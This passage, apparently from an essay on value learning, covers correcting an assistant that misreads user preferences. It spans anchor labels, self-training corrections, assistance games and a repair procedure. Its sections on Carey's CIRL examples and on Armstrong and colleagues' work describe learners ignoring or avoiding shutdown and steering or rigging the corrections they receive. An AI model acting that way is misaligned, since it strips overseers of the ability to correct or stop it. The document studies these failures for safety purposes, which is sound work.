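The human answers have hardly changed the result. The designers would have to ask roughly 7,500 users to get within five points of the truth this way.

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the human answers to measure the learner's error, and then removes that error from the whole average. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the estimate as

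corrected average = learner's average over everyone − (learner's average on the sample − people's average on the sample)

which here is 80% − (80% − 60%) = 60%.

The 200 answers would have given 60% on their own, but the learner's readings help correct for a random sample that is unrepresentative by chance. If the learner had classified 84% of the sample as "brief", compared with 80% of all users, the sample would probably have contained too many such users, and the formula would have adjusted for this.

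How much this helps depends on the pattern of the learner's mistakes. The variance of the corrected average is

variance of the learner's readings / N + variance of the learner's errors / n

where N is the number of users with only a reading and n is the number who also answered. With N near 10,000, the first term is negligible. If all the mistakes run one way, the learner wrongly classifies 20% of users as "brief" and never makes the opposite mistake. The margin of error is then 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or about 5.5 points, compared with 6.8 points for the human answers alone.

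Now suppose the learner wrongly classifies 30% of users as "brief" and 10% as "detailed". It still reports 80%, and the truth is still 60%, but the errors vary more and the margin grows to 8.3 points. The correction is now less precise than ignoring the learner. To prevent this, the designers can multiply the learner's contribution by a weight λ:

people's average on the sample + λ × (learner's average over everyone else − learner's average on the sample)

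The best λ is roughly the covariance between the learner's readings and people's answers, divided by the variance of the readings. It is 0.75 when the mistakes are all in one direction and 0.125 when they are in both directions. With the best λ, 200 answers combined with the readings are as informative as 320 answers alone in the first case and 202 in the second.

This correction gives the right average but doesn't identify the 2,000 or more users the learner has misread. To give those users the answers they want, the designers have to correct what the learner learns.

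### Correcting the training

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, apply the same idea to the *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Their loss is

average loss on everyone's pseudo-labels − average loss on the sample's pseudo-labels + average loss on the sample's human labels

Ordinary self-training has the same three parts, but it divides the last two by the total number of cases instead of the number of human labels. With 200 human labels among 10,000 cases, the new loss gives each correction 50 times as much weight, which accounts for the difference between 79.6% and 60% in the example. If the pseudo-labels are perfect, the last two parts cancel and the learner benefits from all 10,000 cases. If they are useless, the first two parts cancel with enough data and the learner relies on the human labels.

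The heavy weight can also make training unstable. Zhu and colleagues saw this in early tests when they trained on this loss directly, so they phased the correction in gradually. With human labels for 20% of a set of 120,000 photographs, their method made one image classifier 5.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary self-training did. On a much smaller set, it improved accuracy only slightly and sometimes reduced it. For detecting objects around a self-driving car, the method helped when a sixteenth of the labels were human but did slightly worse than self-training when a quarter were.

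The guarantee depends on two conditions that a value learner could easily break. The first is that the labelled cases resemble the unlabelled ones. Suppose that half of all users type on phones, but 80% of those who answer the designers' questions do. Each phone user's answer should then count 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times, and each laptop user's 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. The method is called "doubly robust" because the estimate is correct if either the weights are right or the pseudo-labels have the right loss on average for every kind of case. But designers can only weight for differences they know about, and people who answer questions may differ from those who don't in ways that the logs don't record.

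The second condition is that the model producing the pseudo-labels hasn't learned from the human labels used to measure its errors. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeDPO* what goes wrong otherwise. A model that has memorised the 200 answers makes no mistakes on those 200 users, so the measured error is zero and the correction disappears, even if the model still misreads everyone else. A bootstrapped value learner is likely to have this problem, because it labels new data with a model trained on the old anchors. One way to avoid it is to train the labeller on half the anchors and measure its errors on the other half.

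Pham and colleagues applied the corrected loss to image generators, using 1,250 human preferences and 3,750 from a separate vision-language model that agreed with people on about 80% of pairs. On PickScore, an automatic predictor of human preference, the smaller generator scored 21.76 when trained on the human labels alone and 21.71 when trained on both sets of labels without correction. With the correction, it scored 21.91, about the same as with 5,000 human labels (21.88). For the larger generator, the correction added 0.22 points when the separate model supplied the labels, but only 0.02 when the generator labelled pairs itself. The differences are small and the scores aren't human judgments, but they fit the argument for a separate labeller.

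### Trading bias for steadier training

Neural networks learn from a long series of small batches, and each batch may contain only a few human labels, so a loss that is right on average can still give very noisy updates. Shoham and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with PP-SSL, which adjusts the weight λ during training. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for methods of this kind, the number of human labels sets a minimum noise level if those labels contain any information that the pseudo-labels can't predict. Adding more pseudo-labels can't reduce the noise below that level.

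ABC-Align gets below that level by accepting some bias. Each update combines three *gradients*, which are the changes to the model's parameters that would most quickly reduce its loss on a set of labels:

update = a × H + b × P(unlabelled) + (1 − a − b) × P(sample)

H comes from the human labels, P(sample) from the pseudo-labels on the same cases, and P(unlabelled) from the pseudo-labels on all the other cases. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 trains on pseudo-labels alone. Setting a = 1 gives PP-SSL, with b as λ.

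If B is the size of the pseudo-labels' bias, the update has a bias of (1 − a)B. The designers want the smallest total of squared bias and noise. When unlabelled cases are plentiful, the best choice is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where S is the variance in the human-label gradients that the pseudo-labels can't predict, and n is the number of human labels in the batch. The update should therefore follow the human labels more closely when the learner is badly biased or when the batch contains many human labels. ABC-Align doesn't know these quantities in advance, so it adjusts a and b as it trains.

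In the example where all the mistakes run one way, B is 0.2 and S is 0.15. With 200 human labels, a is 0.98 and the correction is almost complete. With four, a is 0.52, and a learner that trained with this setting throughout would settle at about 70% "brief" when the truth is 60%. This setting may be a good choice for a single update, because an estimate from four answers is extremely noisy. But over thousands of updates the noise averages out and the bias remains, and a value learner would then use its biased beliefs to interpret the next round of remarks. Frankel and colleagues describe a variant that removes the bias over time, which seems safer for a learner that trains on its own readings.

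In the experiments, accepting some bias worked well. The researchers trained reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, keeping human labels for 5% of about 78,000 preference pairs. Other models labelled the rest, and their disagreements with people were concentrated on matters of style, such as length and formatting. The table shows how often the trained reward model chose the response that people preferred:

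| Labeller's agreement with people | Human labels only | Pooled labels | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling did worse than using human labels alone once the labeller's agreement fell to 66%, while ABC-Align did best in every row. ABC-Align gained five points even in the bottom row, which is puzzling because a labeller at chance level gives no information about what people prefer. Some of ABC-Align's advantage may therefore come from steadier updates rather than the content of the pseudo-labels.

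In a separate test, Frankel and colleagues made pseudo-labels by randomly flipping 20% of the human preferences. With human labels for 1% of pairs, ABC-Align reached 77%, PP-SSL 70% and human labels alone 64%. Random flips are easy errors to handle because they tend to cancel out. When the researchers trained a whole chat model with 10% of the preferences flipped, ABC-Align reached 72% with 5% human labels, while ordinary training reached 68% with 30%. ABC-Align also did best on school mathematics. All the trained models were small, and no test had the learner relabel its own data over several rounds, a process in which a tolerated bias could build up.

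### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that, in an important case, an AI judge can't reduce the number of human labels needed to almost nothing. The task is to estimate how often a model's outputs are good, using a few true scores and any number of scores from the judge. If the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the model produces good outputs, then no unbiased method can cut the number of true scores needed by more than half.

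For example, suppose the assistant reads 90% of remarks correctly and the judge is also right 90% of the time. At best, all the judge's mistakes are false alarms, so it flags the 10% of remarks that the assistant misread and another 10% that the assistant read correctly. People still have to find out which half of the flags are real. With this judge, 200 human labels are as informative as 360 without it. If the judge's mistakes are split evenly between false alarms and missed misreadings, 200 labels are only as informative as about 250.

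A judge can agree with people often and still save no labels. If people approve 90% of the assistant's readings, a judge that approved a random 90% would agree with them 82% of the time and report exactly the right average. But the designers couldn't rely on that average without checking it, and the check would take as many labels as measuring the assistant directly.

A weaker judge can even rank models backwards. Suppose the designers use an old version of the assistant to judge new ones, and each new version correctly reads everything the old one read correctly. Whenever a new version fixes one of the old one's mistakes, it disagrees with the judge and loses a point. Dorner and colleagues prove that with only two labels, such as "satisfied" and "dissatisfied", this reverses the ranking completely, so the most improved version comes last.

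In the experiments, using a judge rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half, and did so only when the model being tested was clearly weaker than the judge. On a broad test of knowledge, the reduction was often much smaller.

A judge can save more human scoring if its task is easier than the model's. If it makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the possible saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of eight. A judge could help a lot with missing warnings, because checking whether an answer left out a drug interaction may be easier than writing the answer. But deciding whether "thanks, that's enough" expressed satisfaction is the same task for the judge as for the assistant. Choosing more carefully which cases people score can also help somewhat, because the theorem assumes those cases are picked uniformly at random.

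### Which cases to label

Random samples are best for measuring error but may not be best for reducing it. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied which labels are worth collecting when a model otherwise trains on its own majority votes. They had several small models write eight answers to each of about 17,000 mathematics problems.

The researchers first compared a model trained on the true answers, one trained on its own majority answers, and one trained on its own majority answers after they had used the answer key to remove the wrong ones. The second model improved at first and then deteriorated sharply. Its labels had been getting less accurate before the collapse, so it was learning from more and more of its own mistakes. The third model stayed stable, even though it also learned from its own votes. The wrong labels were therefore the main cause of the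 collapse, and self-training was fairly safe without them.

Some wrong labels do more damage than others. The training method scores each answer relative to the others for the same problem, by subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues calculate these scores once with the true label and once with the pseudo-label, and call the distance between the two lists the *corrective advantage gap*.

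Suppose five of the eight answers agree on the same wrong result. If the other three are all correct, the pseudo-label reverses every score and the gap is 5.7, the largest possible. If none of the other three is correct, the gap is only 2.8. The true label would then give all eight answers the same reward, so it would prevent the harm from the pseudo-label but teach the model nothing. A human label is therefore most valuable where the learner sometimes finds the right reading but more often settles on a wrong one.

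Nobody can calculate the gap without knowing the true label, so the researchers built a method called CARE to predict it. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. A small classifier estimates how likely each majority answer is to be right, using the split of the votes, the lengths of the answers and the model's internal activity.
2. CARE keeps the pseudo-labels that it rates most reliable (the top 25% for the two larger Qwen3 models and 10% for the smallest), and gives less weight to the less certain ones.
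3. A second classifier predicts the gap for the remaining problems. CARE buys true labels for those with the largest predicted gaps, up to 20% of the batch.
4. It discards everything else, which is more than half of the problems.

The table gives average accuracy on six competition mathematics tests. Except where noted in the row, the 80% of problems without true labels kept their majority labels.

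| Labels used in training | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True labels for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True labels for the 20% with the most divided votes | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| True labels for the 20% with the largest actual gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE, with true labels for 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True labels for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

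CARE recovered between 55% and 88% of the benefit of labelling every problem. With true labels for 40% of the problems, the smallest model did as well as it did with full labelling. The advantage was larger on logic puzzles, where the smallest model scored 3.6% with majority votes, 6.4% with a random 20% of true labels and 21.0% with CARE.

The second and third rows suggest that a few anchors may not stabilise a learner by themselves. True labels for a fifth of the problems made almost no difference, whether the researchers chose the problems at random or by how uncertain the model was. When Wang and colleagues discarded the pseudo-labels and trained only on the labelled fifth, each of these methods did better. Much of CARE's benefit therefore seems to come from discarding doubtful labels. None of the methods in the comparison used the amplified correction of doubly robust training, so we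 don't know whether it would have made the random sample effective.

### Keeping a random share

CARE never requests a label for a problem it rates as reliable, and this matters more for values than for mathematics. Its classifiers learn from the labels it requests, so the first classifier gets no feedback on the cases where it was most confident. If the assistant is sure that polite complaints are praise, a method like this would keep the wrong labels and use its budget on other remarks. More votes on the same remarks wouldn't reveal the mistake.

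Suppose the assistant interprets 10,000 remarks. It is confident about 8,000 of them and misreads 10% of those, and it is unsure about the other 2,000 and misreads 40% of those. Each group contains 800 mistakes. If the designers label 200 remarks from the unsure group, they will find about 80 mistakes, but they will learn nothing about the 800 mistakes in the confident group.

If the designers instead draw 50 of the 200 labels at random from all the remarks, about 40 will fall in the confident group. They then have a 98.5% chance of finding at least one confident mistake, and on average they find four. They still find about 64 mistakes in the unsure group. Missing a few of the easier mistakes is worthwhile because the designers learn that half of all the mistakes are in the confident group.

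The random share also lets them estimate the total number of mistakes. A confident remark had about a 1 in 200 chance of being labeled, so each mistake found among those remarks stands for about 200. An unsure remark had about a 1 in 12.5 chance. The estimate is therefore 4 × 200 + 64 × 12.5 = 1,600 mistakes, which matches the true total. It is a rough estimate because half of it rests on only four mistakes. Weighting could not have produced even a rough estimate for cases that had no chance of selection.

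A quarter of the budget is a reasonable minimum for the random share. Fifty random labels have a 92% chance of including at least one example of a misreading that affects 5% of remarks, but only a 39% chance if it affects 1%. Designers who want to measure a change reliably need the larger samples used for detecting drift.

### When the anchors are biased

One objection is that human judgments are biased too, so anchors only replace the learner's prejudices with the raters'. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review studies in which annotators' beliefs and identities influenced which language they labelled toxic, and in which datasets and models matched the judgments of Western, white, younger and college-educated people more closely. They also discuss a study which found that people comparing chatbot answers tend to favour those that match the user's own views, so a learner that trusted such labels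 could conclude that people want flattery.

Shared influences also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. If the errors in 200 judgments have a pairwise correlation of only 0.05, the average of those judgments is about as precise as the average of 18 independent ones. Two hundred labels from one team in one week may therefore provide much less evidence than the formulas above assume.

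Any bias in the anchors carries over to the corrected estimate. If the 200 users in the example overstated their preference for brief answers by five points, the corrected average would be 65% when the truth was 60%, which is still much closer than 80%. Anchors improve the estimate as long as their bias is smaller than the learner's. Unlike a pseudo-label's bias, which can grow just because the learner becomes more confident, theirs doesn't, provided the assistant hasn't already changed what people are used to.

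Anchors can make things worse when the raters are less reliable than the learner. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt point out that their results apply to any biased evaluator, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. If most crowdworkers judge a user's remarks less accurately than the assistant does, even a huge number of their labels can at most halve the number of judgments needed from someone who knows the right answer, usually the user herself when the remark is about what she wanted. Designers can treat the crowdworkers' labels as another set of pseudo-labels and correct them with fewer answers from users.

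Users' answers also need checking, because people misremember and sometimes say what they think they ought to want. The designers can ask some of the same questions in different weeks and with different wording, and compare the answers with what users choose when they see both versions of a reply. Where these sources disagree, the designers have found a bias that they would have missed by collecting more labels from any one source. If the disagreement remains after users have had time to think, more measurement won't settle which answer counts, so the assistant should keep both possibilities open.

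## Keeping corrections effective and repairing a learner that has locked in

A correction works only if the learner interprets it as a correction. Suppose the brief-or-detailed assistant is 99% sure that its user wants brief answers, and she writes "please give me more detail from now on". The assistant could record this as a plain request, but it could also conclude that she meant only the current topic or was being sarcastic about its last answer. Both of those conclusions fit what it already believes, and if it stores either one, she can repeat herself for months without effect. An anchor label can fail in the same way, because the learner treats it as more evidence to interpret.

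If the designers make every anchor final, the learner can never reconsider a label, so it will also keep the labels that people got wrong.

### The case for reinterpretable feedback

In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that a system should keep everything open to revision, including all the feedback it receives, because no feedback is perfect. If people can say how sure they are, the system can allow for ordinary slips. Systematic biases also call for *reinterpretable feedback*, which lets the system revise its view of what old feedback meant. For example, a learner might infer after 10,000 ratings that its raters favour answers that flatter them. If the meaning of a rating is fixed, the learner has to go on flattering people, but if it can reinterpret the ratings, it can separate the taste for flattery from everything else they show.

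Demski also wants people to be able to criticise how a system thinks, as our user does when she writes "don't take my thanks as a complaint". This *process-level feedback* should reach every part of the system, including the part that handles such feedback, because people couldn't correct mistakes in an exempt part. One commenter suggests that the system could log its thoughts and have a component judge the log and modify the system, including the component itself. Such a change might remove the ability to make good changes later, though the commenter expects that designers could overcome this. The reply is that it's unclear how such a system should update at all, since its trust in a hypothesis can depend on its trust in that same hypothesis.

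Like the proposal to treat source code as a message, full openness leaves no safeguard for a learner that starts outside the basin of attraction, and a learner that has locked in a misreading is already outside it.

### Why a confident learner stops deferring

Perhaps the learner would accept corrections without a fixed rule requiring it to, because it is unsure what people want and they know more about that than it does. Researchers study this idea in *assistance games*, where an AI system tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is.

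Suppose that the right action is worth 1, the wrong one −1 and doing nothing 0. The learner's plan is right with probability p, and a person who reviews the plan makes the wrong decision with probability e. Then

value of acting without asking = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

value of letting the person decide = p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e

Deferring is better only when the learner is more likely to be wrong than the person (1 − p > e). If the person is wrong 5% of the time, a learner that is 60% confident should defer (an expected value of 0.55, against 0.20 for going ahead), but one that is 99% confident should go ahead (0.98, against 0.94 for deferring).

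Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a system uncertain about its goal has an even better option than letting people shut it down, which is to learn the goal by observing them. Once it has learned all it can, its uncertainty gives it no further reason to defer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about the colour, so it has no reason to ask whether anyone wants paperclips.

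Whether this is a flaw depends on where the learner's confidence came from. If the learner knows better than a person who is about to make a mistake, obeying that person helps nobody. But the crude assistant's confidence rose from 60% to 97% after three uninformative remarks, and by this calculation that is enough for it to overrule a user who is wrong 5% of the time.

### How a faulty model defeats a shutdown button

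Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives worked examples of what happens when the learner's model is wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the best-known kind of assistance game.) In one, a system chooses between a bold plan and a safe one. There are two equally likely kinds of person, and the system has to infer from the person's orders which kind it serves. In 10% of cases, a programmer has also made a sign error in the formula for the person's values:

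| | True value | Value with the sign error |
|---|---|---|
| Bold plan, first kind of person | 2 | 2 |
| Bold plan, second kind of person | −50 | 54 |
| Safe plan, either kind | 1 | 1 |

The faulty system always chooses the bold plan, because that plan looks better whichever kind of person the system serves. It can infer the kind correctly and still ignore the order. A faulty system meets the second kind of person 5% of the time, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the expected value of the whole game is −1.05.

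Adding a shutdown option worth 0 leaves the expected value negative, because the faulty system calculates that carrying on is worth at least 2 and ignores the instruction to shut down. Carey then hard-codes the system to obey that one instruction. The person orders the safe plan, and orders a shutdown if the system picks the bold one. This yields 1 in the 90% of cases where the system works and 0 otherwise, an expected value of 0.9.

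The hard-coded rule fails if the system can avoid the situation in which the button works. Designers could try to remove the incentive to avoid it by making the reward for shutting down equal to the reward the system would otherwise have expected. Carey shows that this is fragile, because even the slightest gain from avoiding the button would make the system prefer to avoid it.

Carey also found a case where the test of a learner's first orders fails. In this test, the learner obeys a person's first orders and is checked on whether it would have chosen the same actions. Suppose our assistant doesn't distinguish a short answer with a safety warning from one without. The user always picks the version with the warning, but the assistant records each choice only as "short", so it predicts her choices perfectly and passes the test. It then leaves the warnings out when it starts choosing for itself.

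According to Carey, a wrong prior can cause the same trouble as a wrong formula. In the extreme case, a learner gives "she wants detail" a probability of zero, and no remark can raise it. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* accepts that this is a problem but points out that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. That is fair, but people need a shutdown button most when someone has made such a mistake. Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong, as long as the system has no incentive to disable it.

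### Learners that can steer what they learn

A learner can misread corrections, and if it acts on its estimate while still forming it, it may also influence which corrections it gets. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that would rule out that influence.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent only discovers facts that were settled independently of its actions. Formally, for every reward function R and every history of actions and observations,

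P(R given history) = sum over environments of P(R given environment) × P(environment given history)

where the link from environment to reward function doesn't depend on what the agent does. A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change, on average, what it will end up learning. Whatever policy it follows, the expected reward function is the same. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones are still influenceable.

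The main example is a child who will follow the career advice of the first parent they ask. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 by the standard for bankers, and becoming a doctor earns 1 by the standard for doctors.

| What the child believes about the parents | What kind of learning this is |
|---|---|
| They agree, with equal chances of "banker" and "doctor" | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
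| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the last row, the child determines the answer by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 it would get from the father's answer, even though asking her is worse by both standards. In a small simulation where both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking either of them. Without an answer, it gave each career equal weight and went for the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9. By the standard its parents would have given it, this earned −0.1, whereas going straight for the doctor's reward would have earned 0.9.

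An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can change its goal to having the other side win. It does so because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is 50% either way, so it hasn't rigged anything on average.

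Our assistant could do something similar if the user is hurried on weekdays and relaxed on Sundays. If it can predict that she will ask for brevity on a Monday and for detail on a Sunday, it can choose which preference it learns by choosing when to ask. A learner can misread people without any incentive to influence their answers, but training that rewards high ratings could give it an incentive to ask on weekdays, because short answers are easier to get right.

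Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on a counterfactual. An agent that has to follow whatever message is in an envelope an hour from now can write the message itself. If it instead has to follow what a person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, writing its own message gains it nothing. The assistant's designers can approximate this by fixing the questions and their timing before the assistant has formed an estimate. The questions would then meet the same condition as anchor labels.

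The main difficulty is that people also want to be able to change their minds about how the learner should learn. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make it unriggable, the designers would have to define a great deal rigorously in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. They therefore can't fully protect the process from the learner's influence while remaining completely free to correct the learner later.

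### Protecting some corrections and not others

It is more practical to protect a few corrections absolutely and leave the rest open to revision. Designers can start with actions that mean the same thing under every hypothesis, such as pressing "stop", "undo" or "forget this". Ordinary code should carry these out without using the model to interpret what the user meant. Designers can protect anchor labels similarly by letting the learner dispute a label but allowing only a person to change it. This keeps some of what Demski wants, since mistaken labels can still be corrected, but people can review only a limited number of disputes.

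The designers can also limit how far the learner's trust in a person may fall. If the learner infers values and reliability together, it can explain away contrary choices by setting the reliability parameter β to 0. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure of "brief" and the user repeatedly picks a long answer over a short one. With the values used earlier (1 for the preferred version and 0 for the other), each choice divides the odds of 99 to 1 by e^β:

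| Lowest β allowed | Long answers she must pick to bring "brief" below 50%, if β is at its minimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 |

The floor can mislead the learner when someone really does choose carelessly. If a user clicks at random 100 times, a learner that starts undecided and uses a β of 0.5 has a 37% chance of ending up more than 99% sure of a preference she doesn't have. A floor therefore suits deliberate statements better than casual clicks. It also doesn't help with remarks the learner misunderstands, because a high β gives a misread remark more weight.

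A written rule can cover more situations. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, announces a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. Models should understand people's intentions well enough to use judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, while treating instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new section on how conversations and stored memories should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) adds that the new version tells models to cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them.

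This rule would settle our opening example in the user's favour, because "Please give me more detail from now on" is an instruction and the note "prefers brief answers" is an inference. But the word "ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions, and the model itself has to recognise them. The rule also gives little help with "thanks, that's enough", which may not be an instruction. Ambiguous corrections like this are hard cases, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new examples for not teaching a model what to do in hard cases, because several considerations already settle their answers.

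The three measures protect against different failures, so a sensible design would use them together. Code would carry out explicit commands, a floor would keep clear statements from losing all their weight, and the written rule would guide the interpretation of everything else. None of them undoes a misreading that the learner has already stored in its notes or parameters.

### Why telling it again may not be enough

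Ordinary conversations offer the best evidence on how well a language model recovers from its own early guesses. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 complete requests from existing tests into pieces. The requests covered code, database queries, tool use, school mathematics, table descriptions and summaries. One request was to work out how long someone needs to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before he's ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers one message at a time.

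Across more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, performance fell by an average of 39% when the pieces of a request arrived one at a time. When the same pieces came together in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the request lost very little information.

Laban and Hayashi attribute much of the loss to early assumptions. The models tended to guess at missing facts and propose a full answer too early, then relied too heavily on that answer once they had the facts. Their best attempts got only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. Reasoning models did no better. In a smaller test with two models, even splitting a request into two pieces caused the problem.

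The next experiment matters most for repair. With two models and four of the tasks, the simulated user repeated the earlier pieces, either in every message or in one final message:

| How the model received the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One at a time, repeating earlier pieces in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |
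| One at a time, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the model recovered only about half of what it had lost, even though the final message contained everything it needed. The same facts worked far better in a fresh conversation, without the model's earlier replies. Laban and Hayashi advise users to gather their requirements and start a new conversation. They suggest asking the model to consolidate what the user has said so far, but a model that has misread the user may write the misreading into the summary, so it is safer to copy the user's original messages.

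The users were simulated and the tasks had checkable answers, so the figures don't measure how often models misjudge what people value. There was no loss on translation, where the model could handle each piece separately. The effect seems to require a task in which each new fact changes the whole answer, as is often the case when working out what somebody wants.

### Newer models

The problem has shrunk but persists. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on five models. On a 100-point scale, the loss ranged from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B, with Grok 4.5 at 16.4. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss on questions that require combining several facts, and none of the document search methods eliminated it. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score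 fell from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first turn. That comparison is looser because a patient's follow-up question may be harder than the first.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier replies caused the failures. They replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, a net gain of 108 successes in 1,924 conversations. Results improved a lot on tool use but got worse on code, where earlier replies probably contained useful work. Replacements padded to the original length had almost the same effect as short ones, so the benefit didn't come merely from shortening the conversation.

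They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 64% of the conversations at least one helped. A reply's recency hardly predicted whether removing it would help. When the researchers reran the tests that had shown the strongest effects, only 43 of 60 effects kept the same direction in all three runs. A designer therefore can't reliably repair a conversation by deleting the latest reply or all the replies.

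Shortening the history also gives mixed results. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how assistants use past evidence before and after compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter version. Two small Qwen3-VL models partly recovered after compaction, while a larger one kept getting worse.

Models can learn to cope better when information arrives over several messages. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, first trained small models to ask for missing information instead of guessing. They then had each model answer the same problem twice, once with all the facts in one message and once with the facts spread over a conversation, and trained it to make the second answer resemble the first. On school mathematics, the models then performed 92% to 100% as well in conversation as they did with a single message. Because this is a form of self-training, a model that misreads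 a user even when it sees all her remarks together would learn to misread her the same way when they arrive separately.

### A repair procedure

All this suggests going back to what the user actually said and reading it without the learner's previous conclusions. For an assistant that keeps notes about its users, the designers can proceed as follows:

1. Stop all updates, including new notes and further training. Keep a copy of the current state for comparison, and answer without the suspect notes in the meantime.
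2. Collect the raw evidence, meaning the user's exact words, the choices she made and the options she had at the time. Leave out votes, summaries and profile entries.
3. Read the evidence from several starting points, each in a fresh session, including one that favours the opposite of the current belief.
4. Test the resulting readings on anchor labels that played no part in the rereading. If no version passes, get more evidence from people.
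5. Fix whatever caused the misreading, then resume updates with monitoring.

Suppose the assistant has become 99.9% sure that its user wants brief answers. Its log contains thirty messages saying "thanks, that's enough", six requests for more detail and two for less. Labels from other users show that people who want detail and people who want brevity say "thanks, that's enough" equally often. People who want detail are three times as likely as those who want brevity to ask for more, and people who want brevity are three times as likely as those who want detail to ask for less. If the messages are independent, the thirty thank-yous are not evidence either way, and the other eight messages favour detail by 3⁶/3², or 81 to 1.

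| Confidence in "brief" before rereading | Confidence in "brief" afterwards |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 4.7% |
| 99.9% (the locked-in belief) | 92.5% |

The first three starts agree. The last is a mistake, because the 99.9% already contains the learner's misreadings of the same messages, and using it as a prior counts those messages twice. Whoever runs the repair has to set that belief aside, even though it looks like the result of long experience. The ratio of three also has to come from people or other well-understood users, because a ratio from the locked-in learner could bring the misreading back.

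The starts may agree only because they rest on the same mistaken assumption, so the fourth step needs human labels. If the assistant sent only short answers for months, the designers should also offer her some side-by-side choices before they trust the new reading.

When the misreading is in a trained model's parameters, deleting notes won't remove it. The designers need to return to a version from before the drift, discard the pseudo-labels made since then, relabel the raw remarks and train again. If they saved a version every week for a year, they can find the last good one with about six tests on held-out anchors, each halving the range of weeks in which the fault could have begun. They need to test more versions if accuracy wavered rather than falling once and staying down. For a single conversation, *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) presents a version-control system that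 lets a user return to an earlier point and continue from there.

### What stored interpretations can't tell

The procedure works only if somebody has kept the raw evidence. Suppose the assistant stored only its conclusions, eight for "brief" and two for "detailed". If all ten came from clear requests like those above, they favour "brief" by 3⁶, or 729 to 1. If the eight for "brief" were all guesses about thank-yous, the two remaining requests favour "detailed" by 9 to 1. The stored record is identical in both cases, so rereading it can't show which is true.

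Some of the record may still be useful. If the designers know what the learner believed when it recorded each entry, they can give more weight to entries that contradicted that belief, since these probably came from clear remarks. Anchor labels can correct the average across all users, but they won't show which of one user's votes to reverse.

Nobody can recover the rest, including the wording that might have shown sarcasm, the remarks that the learner discarded as irrelevant, and the options a user had when she made a choice. If the entries have no dates, the designers can't tell a misreading from a preference that has since changed. They then have to delete the profile, start from a general prior and ask her again.

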